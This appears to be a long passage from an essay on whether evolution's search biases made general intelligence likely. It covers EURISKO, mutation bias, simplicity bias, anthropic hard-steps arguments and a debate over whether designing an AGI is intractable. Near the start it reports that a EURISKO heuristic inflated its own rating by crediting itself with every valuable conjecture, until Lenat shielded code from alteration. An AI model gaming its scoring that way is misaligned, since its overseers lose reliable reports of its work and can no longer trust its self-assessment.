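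Lenat provided much of the guidance himself. Over roughly 1,300 hours of computing, he checked the results about every 12 hours, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the win and EURISKO with 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. Many of the discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

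The choice of language mattered as much as the heuristics. Lenat's earlier program AM had discovered mathematical concepts by making small edits to short pieces of LISP code. Lenat concluded that this worked because LISP and mathematics are closely related, so an edited definition often still meant something. The same edits to heuristics almost always produced useless rules. He then designed a language that divides each heuristic among dozens of labelled slots, and small edits usually produced meaningful variants again. How often a randomly changed program "just jams", as Schützenberger put it, therefore depends on the language it is written in.

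EURISKO was also an early step towards a seed AI, since its heuristics could change other heuristics. One heuristic reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture. Lenat had to put part of the code where the program could not alter it. He had also hoped that EURISKO would improve its own control code, but its attempts always caused bugs.

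### Do genomes mutate where it helps?

In real organisms, some mutations are more common than others, largely for chemical reasons. For example, cytosine, one of the four DNA letters, mutates more often when it carries a methyl group. This kind of bias does not favour useful changes. Lenat's hypothesis requires mutations to be more common where they help, or at least less common where they do harm.

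Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana* to have found such a pattern in thale cress, a small weed. They used lines of plants in which each generation grew from one randomly chosen seed, which gives selection little chance to remove harmful mutations. Mutations were 58% less frequent inside genes than in nearby DNA, and 37% less frequent in essential genes (the paper's abstract gives a reduction of two-thirds). Chemical features of the DNA and its packaging predicted most of the pattern around genes, and earlier work had linked one of these features to DNA repair.

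Biologists had long objected that protecting a single gene from mutation brings too small an advantage for selection to outweigh chance. Monroe and colleagues answered that a repair system attracted by a common chemical mark protects many genes at once. They estimated that the coding regions of essential genes with this mark total three times the length needed for selection to favour such a system.

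Even if they are right, the bias is weak. Suppose that half of all mutations would otherwise fall inside genes, and that protection prevents 58% of these. The share of mutations outside genes then rises from 50% to 70%, so finding a useful change there takes 1.4 times fewer mutations, a gain of half a bit, but useful changes inside genes become rarer. Protection also doesn't make matching changes occur together, which was the more powerful part of Lenat's idea.

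Other biologists doubt that the pattern exists. According to *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*, critics identified many of the reported mutations as sequencing errors, while Monroe and colleagues maintain that the result survives. They also used genetic variation among wild plants as evidence of low mutation rates inside genes. Charlesworth and Jensen (2022) showed in *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana* that selection against harmful mutations could in principle produce the same variation.

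A reanalysis that kept only the reliable mutations found no protection of essential genes, but Radrizzani and Hurst (2026), in *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate*, note that it had too few mutations to be conclusive. They gathered over 3,500 mutations from the bacterium *E. coli*, along with data from yeast, and compared the counts in each gene with simulations that accounted for neighbouring DNA letters. Essential genes and genes for abundant proteins did not mutate less than others in either species. These results leave little support for a general tendency of genomes to protect their important genes, and none for the cleverer heuristics that Lenat imagined, although they do not test thale cress directly.

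### Common and rare phenotypes

Random mutations in DNA can have strongly biased results because of how genetic sequences (*genotypes*) map to what they produce (*phenotypes*). In the maps that biologists have studied, most genotypes produce one of a small minority of phenotypes. Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020), in *From genotypes to organisms*, call this bias one of the most striking properties these maps share, and add that it need not favour what is best for the organism.

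RNA is the standard example because a computer can predict how a short strand folds. In *The arrival of the frequent* (2014), Schaper and Louis examined all 1.1 trillion RNA sequences of 20 letters, which fold into only 11,219 patterns of paired letters. They then simulated a population that began with one common pattern and recorded when mutation first produced each of the others. The most frequent patterns appeared within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, 42% of the patterns that a single mutation could produce had still not appeared, and Schaper and Louis estimated that finding all of them would take more than 10¹³ generations.

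Whether this counts as search bias depends on whether the search space is genotypes or phenotypes. Drawing sequences uniformly is unbiased across genotypes but very biased across phenotypes, because each pattern turns up in proportion to the number of sequences that fold into it.

Schaper and Louis derived a formula for the waiting time. Let N be the population size, L the number of letters in the genome, μ the mutation rate per letter, and φ the chance that a mutation of the present phenotype produces the new one. In a genetically diverse population, the median time until the new phenotype first appears is

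T = ln 2 / (NLμφ).

If nearly all individuals have the same genotype, a larger population helps much less, but T is still proportional to 1/φ. φ is approximately F, the fraction of all genotypes that produce the new phenotype, so T is roughly proportional to 1/F.

For example, a population of 100,000 might produce ten new mutants per generation (NLμ = 10). Two phenotypes would be improvements. The common one has F = 10⁻³ and a fitness advantage of 1%, and the rare one has F = 10⁻⁸ and an advantage of 10%. The table uses the rule that a single copy with advantage s spreads with a probability of about 2s.

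| | Common phenotype | Rare phenotype |
|---|---|---|
| Median generations until it first appears | 69 | 6.9 million |
| Chance that a new copy spreads | 2% | 20% |
| Average generations until a copy appears that will spread | 5,000 | 50 million |

The common phenotype then needs about 2,300 generations to spread through the population, so it typically takes over after about 7,300 generations. The chance that the rare phenotype has appeared at least once by then is about 1 in 1,400. If no single mutation leads from the common phenotype to the rare one, the population may be stuck on the lower of two fitness peaks.

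In Schaper and Louis's simulations of 12-letter RNA, mutations produced one improved pattern about 45 times as often as another, and the frequent pattern usually took over, even when the rare one was much fitter. Differences in how fast variants arise matter because a fitter variant can outgrow its rivals only after it has appeared. Biologists have often argued that these differences hardly matter, because a fitter variant outgrows its rivals exponentially.

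However, a pattern's frequency is an imperfect guide to whether evolution will find it. In the 20-letter experiment, 2,580 of the other patterns were more than one mutation away from the starting pattern, even though some of them were common overall. But a population can change its genotype without changing its phenotype, and so drift to genotypes from which mutation can produce new phenotypes. In *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) review how large connected networks of equivalent genotypes affect such movement. They argue that existing measures of a fitness landscape's shape, such as its number of peaks, are generally poor predictors of whether populations reach the high peaks.

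Adding levels of organisation can also make it easier for evolution to find new phenotypes. Manrubia and colleagues report that in some simple models of protein folding, the networks are so small and disconnected that evolution can hardly find anything new. This problem disappears in a model called toyLIFE, where such proteins also interact with genes and with each other. Nobody can list all the phenotypes of a whole animal, so the evidence of strong bias comes mostly from molecules and small models.

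### A preference for simple structures

The common phenotypes also tend to be simple. Suppose a genome consists of 100 two-way choices. If a structure needs 20 of the choices to be right and the other 80 can be anything, one genome in 2²⁰ produces it, or about one in a million. If it needs 60 right choices, only one in 2⁶⁰ does. A structure that repeats the same part can reuse the same instructions, so it usually needs fewer right choices than an irregular structure of the same size.

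Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input-output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turned this tendency into a bound. Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map*, state it as

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b).

P(x) is the probability that a random input produces the output x, K(x) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. Researchers calculate K(x) by compressing a description of x. With the default values a = 1 and b = 0, an output with K(x) = 10 bits has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, and one with K(x) = 30 bits has a probability of at most 1 in a billion. These are only upper limits, so a simple output can also be rare.

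Dingle, Camargo and Louis found this pattern in RNA folding, a model of plant growth and the solutions of differential equations. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues found it in RNA, protein complexes and a model of the gene network that controls cell division in yeast. A ring of six identical proteins needs only one pair of matching surfaces, while an irregular cluster may need a different pair at every joint.

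They also simulated the evolution of clusters of square tiles. Of the 13,079,255 possible shapes with 16 tiles, only five have all the symmetries of a square. Evolution produced highly symmetrical shapes far more often than it would have if every shape had been equally likely. All 16-tile shapes had the same fitness, so this bias must have come from the map from genotypes to shapes. In real proteins, selection may also favour symmetry, for example because it makes a complex more stable.

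How strongly a map favours simple outputs depends on the slope a, which sets how quickly the upper limit on an output's probability falls as its complexity rises. Hamzi and Dingle studied an equation that produces a sequence of numbers, with random noise added at each step. In three of their tests the slope was between 0.27 and 0.37 instead of the predicted 1, perhaps because of the noise or too small a sample. Twenty extra bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about a million at a slope of 1, but by a factor of only 64 at a slope of 0.3. For some settings of the equation, the bias disappears.

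### Mutations that favour simplicity

In *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2017) used a computable version of Chaitin's model to test whether evolution becomes faster when variation favours simple outputs. The candidates were square grids of zeros and ones, and fitness was the number of cells that matched a target grid. At each step, the program listed all grids within one, two or three changes of the current one and drew from the list until it found an improvement. One version drew uniformly, while the other gave each grid a probability of 2 to the power of minus its estimated complexity.

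The preference for simplicity helped with regular targets, especially the simplest ones. With single changes, it reduced the number of draws by a factor of up to about two or three, and with two changes at once, it reduced them more than tenfold for some targets. The averages leave out runs that failed to find an improvement in time. With double changes on the larger grids, these were mostly runs with uniform drawing. The preference slowed evolution toward random targets and toward the one real biological target in the main comparison, a network of signals between proteins that cells use to control growth. Uniform drawing reached this network in 1,223 steps on average, and the basic version of the simplicity-biased method took 1,722.

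The biased search also tended to keep regular structures. This protects useful structures from later mutations but makes harmful ones hard to remove, and Hernández-Orozco and colleagues had to prevent the program from drawing the same failed grid repeatedly. They measured the search only by the number of draws and assumed that calculating the probabilities takes no time, although it was the most demanding part of the computation. An engineer would have to do that calculation, while a physical map such as RNA folding applies its bias without it.

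### Evolution as learning

A preference for simplicity is general, like the one in Solomonoff's probabilities. Lenat had imagined a more specific bias, shaped by past success. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued that gene networks can acquire such a bias without storing explicit rules.

In a gene network, some genes raise or lower the activity of others, and mutations can change the strength of each connection. If animals repeatedly do better with long legs and long necks together, mutations that connect the genes for the two traits have an immediate advantage, because they make the combination develop more reliably. After that, a mutation that lengthens the legs also tends to lengthen the neck. Neural networks can learn by a similar rule, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together. The result resembles EURISKO's paired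 mutations, but here the connections themselves hold the record of past success.

This does not require foresight, because selection favours each connection for its present benefit. The connection helps in a new environment only if the same combinations are useful there, just as any learner can generalise only if new cases resemble old ones.

In *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017), Kostas Kouvaris and colleagues tested the idea on simulated organisms with 12 traits, arranged in three groups of four. Each trait had two possible values. Each group had two useful settings, so eight of the 4,096 possible combinations were useful. The environment switched between rewarding three of the eight and never rewarded the other five. When connections had no fitness penalty, the gene networks tended to memorise those three, much as an over-trained neural network memorises its examples. When each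 connection slightly reduced fitness, evolution kept the connections within groups and dropped accidental ones between them. Random genotypes then developed into all eight useful forms, including the five that had never been rewarded.

Only one combination in 512 is useful, so a network that produces only the eight useful ones supplies nine bits of bias towards them. This is an answer to the objection that evolution cannot prepare organisms for conditions they have not met. But the experimenters built the regularity into the environments and chose a penalty that suited it. If useful traits had been grouped differently after the change, the same network would have made adaptation harder. Selection also acts only on a fitness score, so the limits in Valiant's theory still apply. Engineers do not start with a bias of this kind.

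### Would such a bias favour minds?

If every connection in a brain needed its own instruction, a bias toward simplicity would make brains extremely unlikely. In Baum's account, the genome instead contains compact rules for building a brain, but even these are much too long to arise at once. With a = 1 and b = 0, a random genome would produce a particular million-bit plan with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

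Evolution can reach such a plan only by adding to it in small pieces, so the length of each addition is what matters. A conditional version of the simplicity bound covers this case by replacing the complexity of the new phenotype with the length of the shortest program that produces it from the present one. One more round of division among the founder cells of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a very short description but could double their number. Redesigning each region separately would take a far longer description. The bias therefore helps if general intelligence is a short edit to an existing animal brain, and hinders if it needs many unrelated new parts. Yudkowsky's remark that human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains is consistent with a short final edit, though the brain that apes already had may have needed a long series of additions.

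Much also depends on whether a general learner has a short description, and artificial neural networks provide some evidence on this. A network's weights (adjustable numbers) determine the function it computes, much as a genotype determines a phenotype. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied small networks that answer yes or no to seven binary inputs. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, such functions. Almost all are complex, but random weights produced simple ones far more often than picking functions uniformly at random would. After training, the networks generalised well when the target function was simple. When the researchers chose initial weights that weakened the bias towards simplicity, the networks generalised worse.

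Much larger networks now write software and prove theorems. Their success suggests that these tasks have a lot of regularity, which a learner that favours simple solutions can find. The code used to train these networks is also fairly short. Evolution might therefore have needed to find only a fairly short plan for a learner and could have left the rest to experience.

There are two reasons for caution. First, engineers tried many kinds of network and kept those that learned well, so human selection partly explains why the networks' bias matches the world. Second, a trained language model has a short description only if the description leaves out its training data, which is largely human writing, whereas an ape's brain had to learn from its surroundings and from other apes.

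## Was intelligence a likely outcome? 1983-2025

A search can be strongly biased towards an outcome and still be very unlikely to reach it. Suppose that finding a general intelligence is a 10,000-bit problem and that evolution has 9,900 bits of bias towards it. Each attempt then has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of success, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If every creature that ever lived counts as one attempt, and there have been 10⁴⁰ of them (the top of the rough range in Baum's 2004 book), the expected number of successes is about 8 billion. With 9,800 bits of bias, that number falls to 6 × 10⁻²¹, so the search is practically certain to fail even though it has 98% of the bits it needs.

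The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance is for the whole history of a planet, 10²⁴ planets would together have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing even one intelligent species.

Nobody knows how many bits intelligence requires or how many of them evolution's bias supplies, and a 1% error in either figure could reverse the conclusion about whether intelligence was likely. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in the history of life on Earth, but that is a single case, and they are here to study it only because it produced intelligence.

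### What our own existence shows

Moravec and Chalmers inferred from human evolution that people could build an intelligent machine. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split this inference into steps and called it the *argument from problem difficulty*. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it was not very hard for evolution. It is therefore not extremely difficult for engineers, who will probably build an intelligent machine before long.

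Inferring from evolution's success that engineers can also produce intelligence requires separate evidence about what engineers can do. Someone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because on that view engineers might solve even problems that were too hard for evolution.

Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on the earlier step, the inference that because evolution produced intelligence, doing so was not hard. They compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level intelligence, which develops on most planets with life. In the other, there is no such path, and human-level intelligence develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In either case, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

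The physicist Brandon Carter had illustrated the problem with a mousetrap. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983), he imagines someone who is losing wheat from a barn and suspects either mice or rats. The first animal in the trap is a mouse. If the trap is too small for rats, this is little evidence against the mice, because the trap would almost certainly have caught a mouse first whichever animal was taking the wheat. Earth is likewise the first planet we can examine, and it was bound to have life on it.

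Philosophers disagree about whether merely existing is evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

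Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some *reference class*, such as all humans. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is, so your room number is a hundred times as likely after heads.

Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so it starts out a hundred times as likely. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, and the two effects cancel.

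| | Chance of heads before seeing the room number | Chance of heads after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-Indication Assumption | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The two assumptions lead to different conclusions about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, all observers find that evolution succeeded, so the observation favours neither easy nor hard evolution. Under SIA, the observation multiplies the odds of easy evolution over hard by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because easy evolution produces that many times more observers like us. Even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely as easy evolution, someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was not hard.

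SIA is difficult to trust because it overrides nearly any biological evidence. It also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, if we gave that any initial probability above zero. Its support for easy evolution is also limited, because if intelligence arose very quickly everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours.

Biological evidence matters more under SSA. Suppose that echolocation evolves either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, and that both seem equally likely at first. Observers can exist without echolocation, so finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first. The useful evidence is therefore about things we could have existed without.

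### Intelligence in other animals

Clever animals outside the human line are evidence of this kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror test for self-recognition.

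Biologists call it *convergent evolution* when separate lineages independently evolve a similar ability. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, starting from the worm-like ancestor, complex learning and tool use did not need extraordinary luck. This rules out some ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, so we should be less confident that it was hard.

The conclusion assumes that these animals' brains could in principle evolve further. A chess program beats people at chess, but its methods don't extend to other tasks, and an octopus's brain may likewise work in a way that could never lead to human-level thought. Similar behaviour cannot settle this, but similar circuits would be better evidence. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al., 2025) compared the developing brains of chicks, geckos and mice. The sensory circuits of birds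 and mammals are laid out similarly, but the corresponding neurons form at different times and in different regions of the embryo's brain, which suggests that the two lineages evolved the circuits separately. The finding concerns only sensory processing, though, and both lineages inherited the same basic forebrain from their common ancestor.

A trait that evolved many times may also have depended on an unlikely feature inherited from a common ancestor. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor already had. The worm-like ancestor of humans and octopuses may similarly have had some obscure feature that makes intelligence possible and that almost never evolves. It had neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom count the nervous system among the features that evolved only once.

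No other living species has gone from a crow's abilities to a human's, so animals don't show that this last step is easy. Humans may be partly responsible, because they took over the way of life of a dominant tool-user, and other human species such as the Neanderthals are extinct. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, most observers will find no other technological species on their planet, even where intelligence evolves easily.

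### A drive towards complexity, or a drift

The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that if being smart were simply better, many more lineages should have become smart. In a passage quoted in *Evolution and complexity* (Miconi, 2008), he pointed out that of more than 28 major groups of animals, only the one that includes vertebrates evolved intelligence, with the octopus group as a doubtful second. Within the vertebrates' group, only one small branch of the primates evolved high intelligence.

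This is good evidence against a general pressure towards intelligence, but weaker evidence about how likely intelligence is to appear somewhere. If each of a million lineages had a 1 in 100,000 chance of evolving intelligence, nearly all would fail, but the probability that at least one would succeed is 99.995%.

The palaeontologist Daniel McShea made a similar distinction for complexity in general. In a *driven* trend, lineages throughout the tree of life tend to become more complex. In a *passive* trend, lineages gain and lose complexity with no overall tendency either way, but none can fall below the minimum needed to live. Because life began near that minimum, the maximum complexity rises as lineages spread out. Stephen Jay Gould argued that the rise of complexity was passive, and noted that bacteria have always been the dominant form of life. He accepted that the most complex organisms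 had become more complex over time, though some writers took him to deny it.

A simple model shows how different the two kinds of trend are. Let a million independent lineages start at the minimum complexity and take 10,000 steps, each equally likely to go up or down by one. The average lineage ends about 80 steps up, and the most complex about 500. If each step instead has a 55% chance of going up, the average lineage ends about 1,000 steps up. Drift can therefore produce some very complex organisms, but the complexity they reach grows only with the square root of time.

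Miconi concludes that the overall trend was most likely passive, although selection has driven complexity upwards in particular lineages. The large primate brain must have brought some advantage, because it uses so much energy. But simplicity can be an advantage too, and Darwin asked what an intestinal worm would gain by being highly organised. Even in arms races between species, a simple opponent that exploits a weak point often beats a complex one. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, likewise saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to grow more complex. They suggested that complexity rose through a few major changes in how organisms store and pass on information, such as the origin of cells with a nucleus.

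Intelligence could therefore be likely even without a bias towards complexity. Its likelihood would then depend on how many lineages explore and how difficult the rarest transitions leading to it are. The dates of those transitions are some evidence of how difficult they were.

### Carter's coincidence

Carter noticed that intelligence took roughly half the available time to evolve. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and he took the Sun's lifetime of about ten billion years as the limit. The evolution of brains and the burning of hydrogen in the Sun seem unrelated, so there is no obvious reason for them to take similar amounts of time.

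The average time that evolution needs to produce intelligence could be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, about the same, or much longer. If it were much shorter, observers should usually appear on young planets, and Carter knew of no reason why we should have been so late. He also thought it unlikely in advance that two unrelated processes would take about the same time, so he concluded that the average time is much longer. If so, most planets never produce observers, and those that do must produce them before their star ends life there, usually fairly late.

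Carter attributed the delay to a small number of *hard steps*, necessary transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet. A step this rare is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the available time. If n such steps must happen in order within a habitable lifetime T, the chance that they all do is proportional to Tⁿ. On the few planets where they do, their dates are distributed like n random points on a line of length T. The average gap between neighbouring steps and the average time left after the last step are therefore both T/(n + 1).

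The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with an example about locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. A burglar has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, one after another. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We look only at successful attempts, which are about one in 10,000. In one of these, the times, sorted by length, were 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks took roughly their usual times, but the three hard ones took similar times to each other, even though their averages differ by up to a factor of 100. A lock that takes a million years on average would also take about a quarter of an hour in successful attempts.

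The record of life on Earth can therefore help to count the hard steps, but it provides almost no evidence of how hard each one was. Carter originally estimated one or two hard steps. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in only about a billion years. That leaves less time after our arrival, which implies more steps. Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

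The number of hard steps cannot be very large. On planets where all n steps happen within the habitable period T, the chance that they are complete by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. With 4.5 billion years gone and 1.1 billion left, this is about 80% for one step, just over 20% for seven, and about 3 in ten billion for 100. Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolution cannot have relied on luck at hundreds of separate hard steps, and that ordinary evolution must have been sufficient between the few there were. They also infer that at most one hard step is likely in the six million years since our lineage split from the chimpanzees'.

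The dates limit the number of steps at which evolution's bias fell far short, but not the size of any shortfall. At a single hard step, the bias could have fallen short by ten bits or ten thousand. Some kinds of luck do not affect the dates at all. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but most early designs can never support human-level thought, and the first design to appear keeps out all others. Most planets would then never produce human-level thought, and those that did would show no delay.

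### How rare are the rare steps?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned Carter's argument into a statistical estimate. They assumed that four transitions were necessary: the origins of life, of complex (*eukaryotic*) cells, which have a nucleus, of sexual reproduction, and of language and intelligence. They then estimated which average waiting times best explain when these transitions happened on Earth, given that we could only observe a planet where all four happened before it became uninhabitable.

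The case of a single transition shows how this works. If its average waiting time is β, and it happened at time t on a planet habitable for a time T, the likelihood of β is

(1/β)e^(−t/β) / (1 − e^(−T/β)).

The division corrects for the selection effect. With t = 4.5 and T = 5.5 billion years, an average wait of 100 million years has a likelihood of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, and one of 5.5 billion years has a likelihood of 0.13. As the average wait β grows without limit, the likelihood approaches 1/T, or 0.18. The date therefore practically rules out very short average waits, but it is about as likely under an average wait of a trillion years as under one of 10¹⁰⁰ years.

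Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many powers of ten. They give substantial probability to the chance of intelligence evolving on a habitable planet being below 1 in 10²⁴, in which case we might be alone in the observable universe. Much of this depends on their assumption, made before looking at the dates, that every power of ten was equally likely. The more powers of ten they allow above the Earth's lifetime, the rarer intelligence looks.

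To justify allowing very long waits, they model an unbiased random search for one particular combination of two-way choices. They compare this to a chain of 300 amino acids having to find its folded shape by trying more than 10²⁸⁵ arrangements. Most real proteins fold within seconds, because the forces on the chain guide it towards the right shape and evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably. The model is most plausible for the origin of life, which had to happen before natural selection could help. Applying it to brains assumes that there was no path of useful intermediate steps, which is what the argument was meant to test.

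Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list findings that would overturn their conclusion, including evidence that a transition happened more than once and a model that explains the long delays without relying on chance.

### A planet that was not ready

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose such a model in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They argue that intelligence arrived late because the Earth was uninhabitable for humans during most of its history. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. Fires in the open air, and so any industry based on burning fuel, need about 88% of today's level. Complex cells need far less, between 0.001 and 0.4%, but even this was probably unavailable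 until more than two billion years ago. If so, Carter's coincidence has a physical explanation, because a slow change in the planet sets the pace of evolution.

Supporters of hard steps had also relied on the fact that some transitions apparently happened only once. Mills and colleagues give other reasons why a likely event might look unique. Later examples may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Biologists long thought that only the ancestor of plants and algae had taken in a bacterium that became its light-harvesting organ, until they recognised a second case in an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Only three light-harvesting species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice. The first group to make a transition may also occupy all the available niches and keep out later groups, or change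 the environment so that the transition cannot happen again.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they grant that the five usual candidates are spaced fairly evenly, as it predicts. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson (2025) replied that this spacing still needs an explanation. He especially emphasised that the gaps between the steps are similar to the time life has left on Earth, which would be a remarkable coincidence if no step was hard. He added that the universe looks empty, so something must make visible civilisations extremely rare. If no step so far was hard, that obstacle would have to be a one-time matter of luck, and it may still be ahead of us.

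The two explanations can also be combined. Andrew Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, points out that the invention of oxygen-producing photosynthesis came hundreds of millions of years before oxygen built up in the air. He adds such delays to the model as periods in which the next step cannot happen. If the delays add up to D, the expected date of the last of n steps becomes

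(nT + D)/(n + 1).

If T is 5.7 billion years and humans arrived 80% of the way through, the best fit is four hard steps without delays, or 2.7 with delays of 1.5 billion years. Watson suggests photosynthesis, complex cells and the origin of humans as three of these steps. If he is right about photosynthesis, the oxygen in the air resulted from luck, and the slow change that Mills and colleagues describe would never begin on most planets.

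Telescopes may be able to test this. If no step was hard, many Earth-like planets should have atmospheres containing oxygen and gases such as methane that would soon disappear unless something kept producing them. If photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers will almost certainly find no such planets. Oxygen alone would be weak evidence of life, since nonliving processes can also produce it.

The result would be more informative about complex life than about minds. Watson counts the human step as unlikely because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. The oxygen figures of Mills and colleagues shorten that period to about 400 million years but don't explain why such a species took so long to appear. That delay is the most relevant one for anyone who wants to design an intelligence. Engineers have electricity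 and don't need to reinvent photosynthesis or complex cells, so intelligent life could be extremely rare for reasons that would not hinder them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore find that SSA moderately supports, and SIA strongly supports, the claim that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve once nervous systems existed.

### Is designing an intelligence intractable?

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a LessWrong post by Squark, starts from the opposite assumption, that luck supplied the essential part of human intelligence. It treats designing a general intelligence as a search for a program that scores as high as possible on a mathematical measure of intelligence. A general intelligence would be a "magic wand" that solves all kinds of problems, and the theory of computation often rules out such universal solutions. Squark conjectured that the search time grows exponentially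 with the length of the program, by analogy with NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast method.

Evolution could not have done such a search either. Squark therefore proposed that it succeeded by a fluke somewhere in an infinite universe, and that we see the success because we are its result. This seemed to require a huge stroke of luck between chimpanzee-like apes and humans. Squark divided the mind into a "hard" module, which appeared by luck in an ape-like ancestor, and an "easy" module, which ordinary selection then quickly improved. On this view, people could not design the hard module from scratch. They would have to extract it from the human brain, and could improve only the easy one.

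The readers who replied found several gaps. Even if difficulty grows exponentially, human-level intelligence may still be within reach, because the growth may become a problem only at a much higher level. Squark agreed that this was possible. Others pointed out that fast methods find good, though imperfect, solutions to many NP-hard problems, and that human intelligence is imperfect too. Squark answered that even approximate solutions can be hard to find. This is true of some problems, but nobody had shown that it is true of designing a mind.

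Another reader objected to placing the lucky step after the chimpanzee. If everything up to the chimpanzee was easy and the rest was hard, engineers should have matched chimpanzees first. Programs of the time could play chess and schedule deliveries, which chimpanzees cannot do, but could not move through a jungle or recognise the objects in it. This suggested that the older abilities were the difficult ones, as Baum had thought. Squark was more confident that a hard step existed than that it came after the chimpanzee. A further reply argued that even if the brain originated by a fluke, every child reliably develops one from a few tens of thousands of genes, so engineers could study that process and reproduce it.

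After a commenter asked whether Squark had read Shulman and Bostrom, Squark read the paper and added a note calling the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified". Squark did not accept SSA or SIA, preferring a theory in which agents choose the best overall policy instead of updating on their own existence. Squark still expected a correct analysis to reach the same conclusion, but the post does not include one.

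The analogy with NP-complete problems has since become somewhat weaker. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was the conjecture that the time needed to solve one such problem, 3-SAT, grows exponentially. The problem is to decide whether some choice of yes-or-no values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounts that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) also refutes it, by giving a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. NP-hardness alone never proved that a search must take exponential time. People usually reached that conclusion by also assuming the hypothesis, which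 has now been refuted.

The refutation does not make the search easy. It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, which is the P versus NP question. Even a search that grows more slowly than exponentially can be impractical. If finding a program of n bits takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, finding one of a million bits still takes about 2^50,000. Using a 3-SAT method to find a program that passes a test of intelligence would also require variables to describe every step of the test. There would be far more variables than bits in the program, so the method might be no faster than trying every program.

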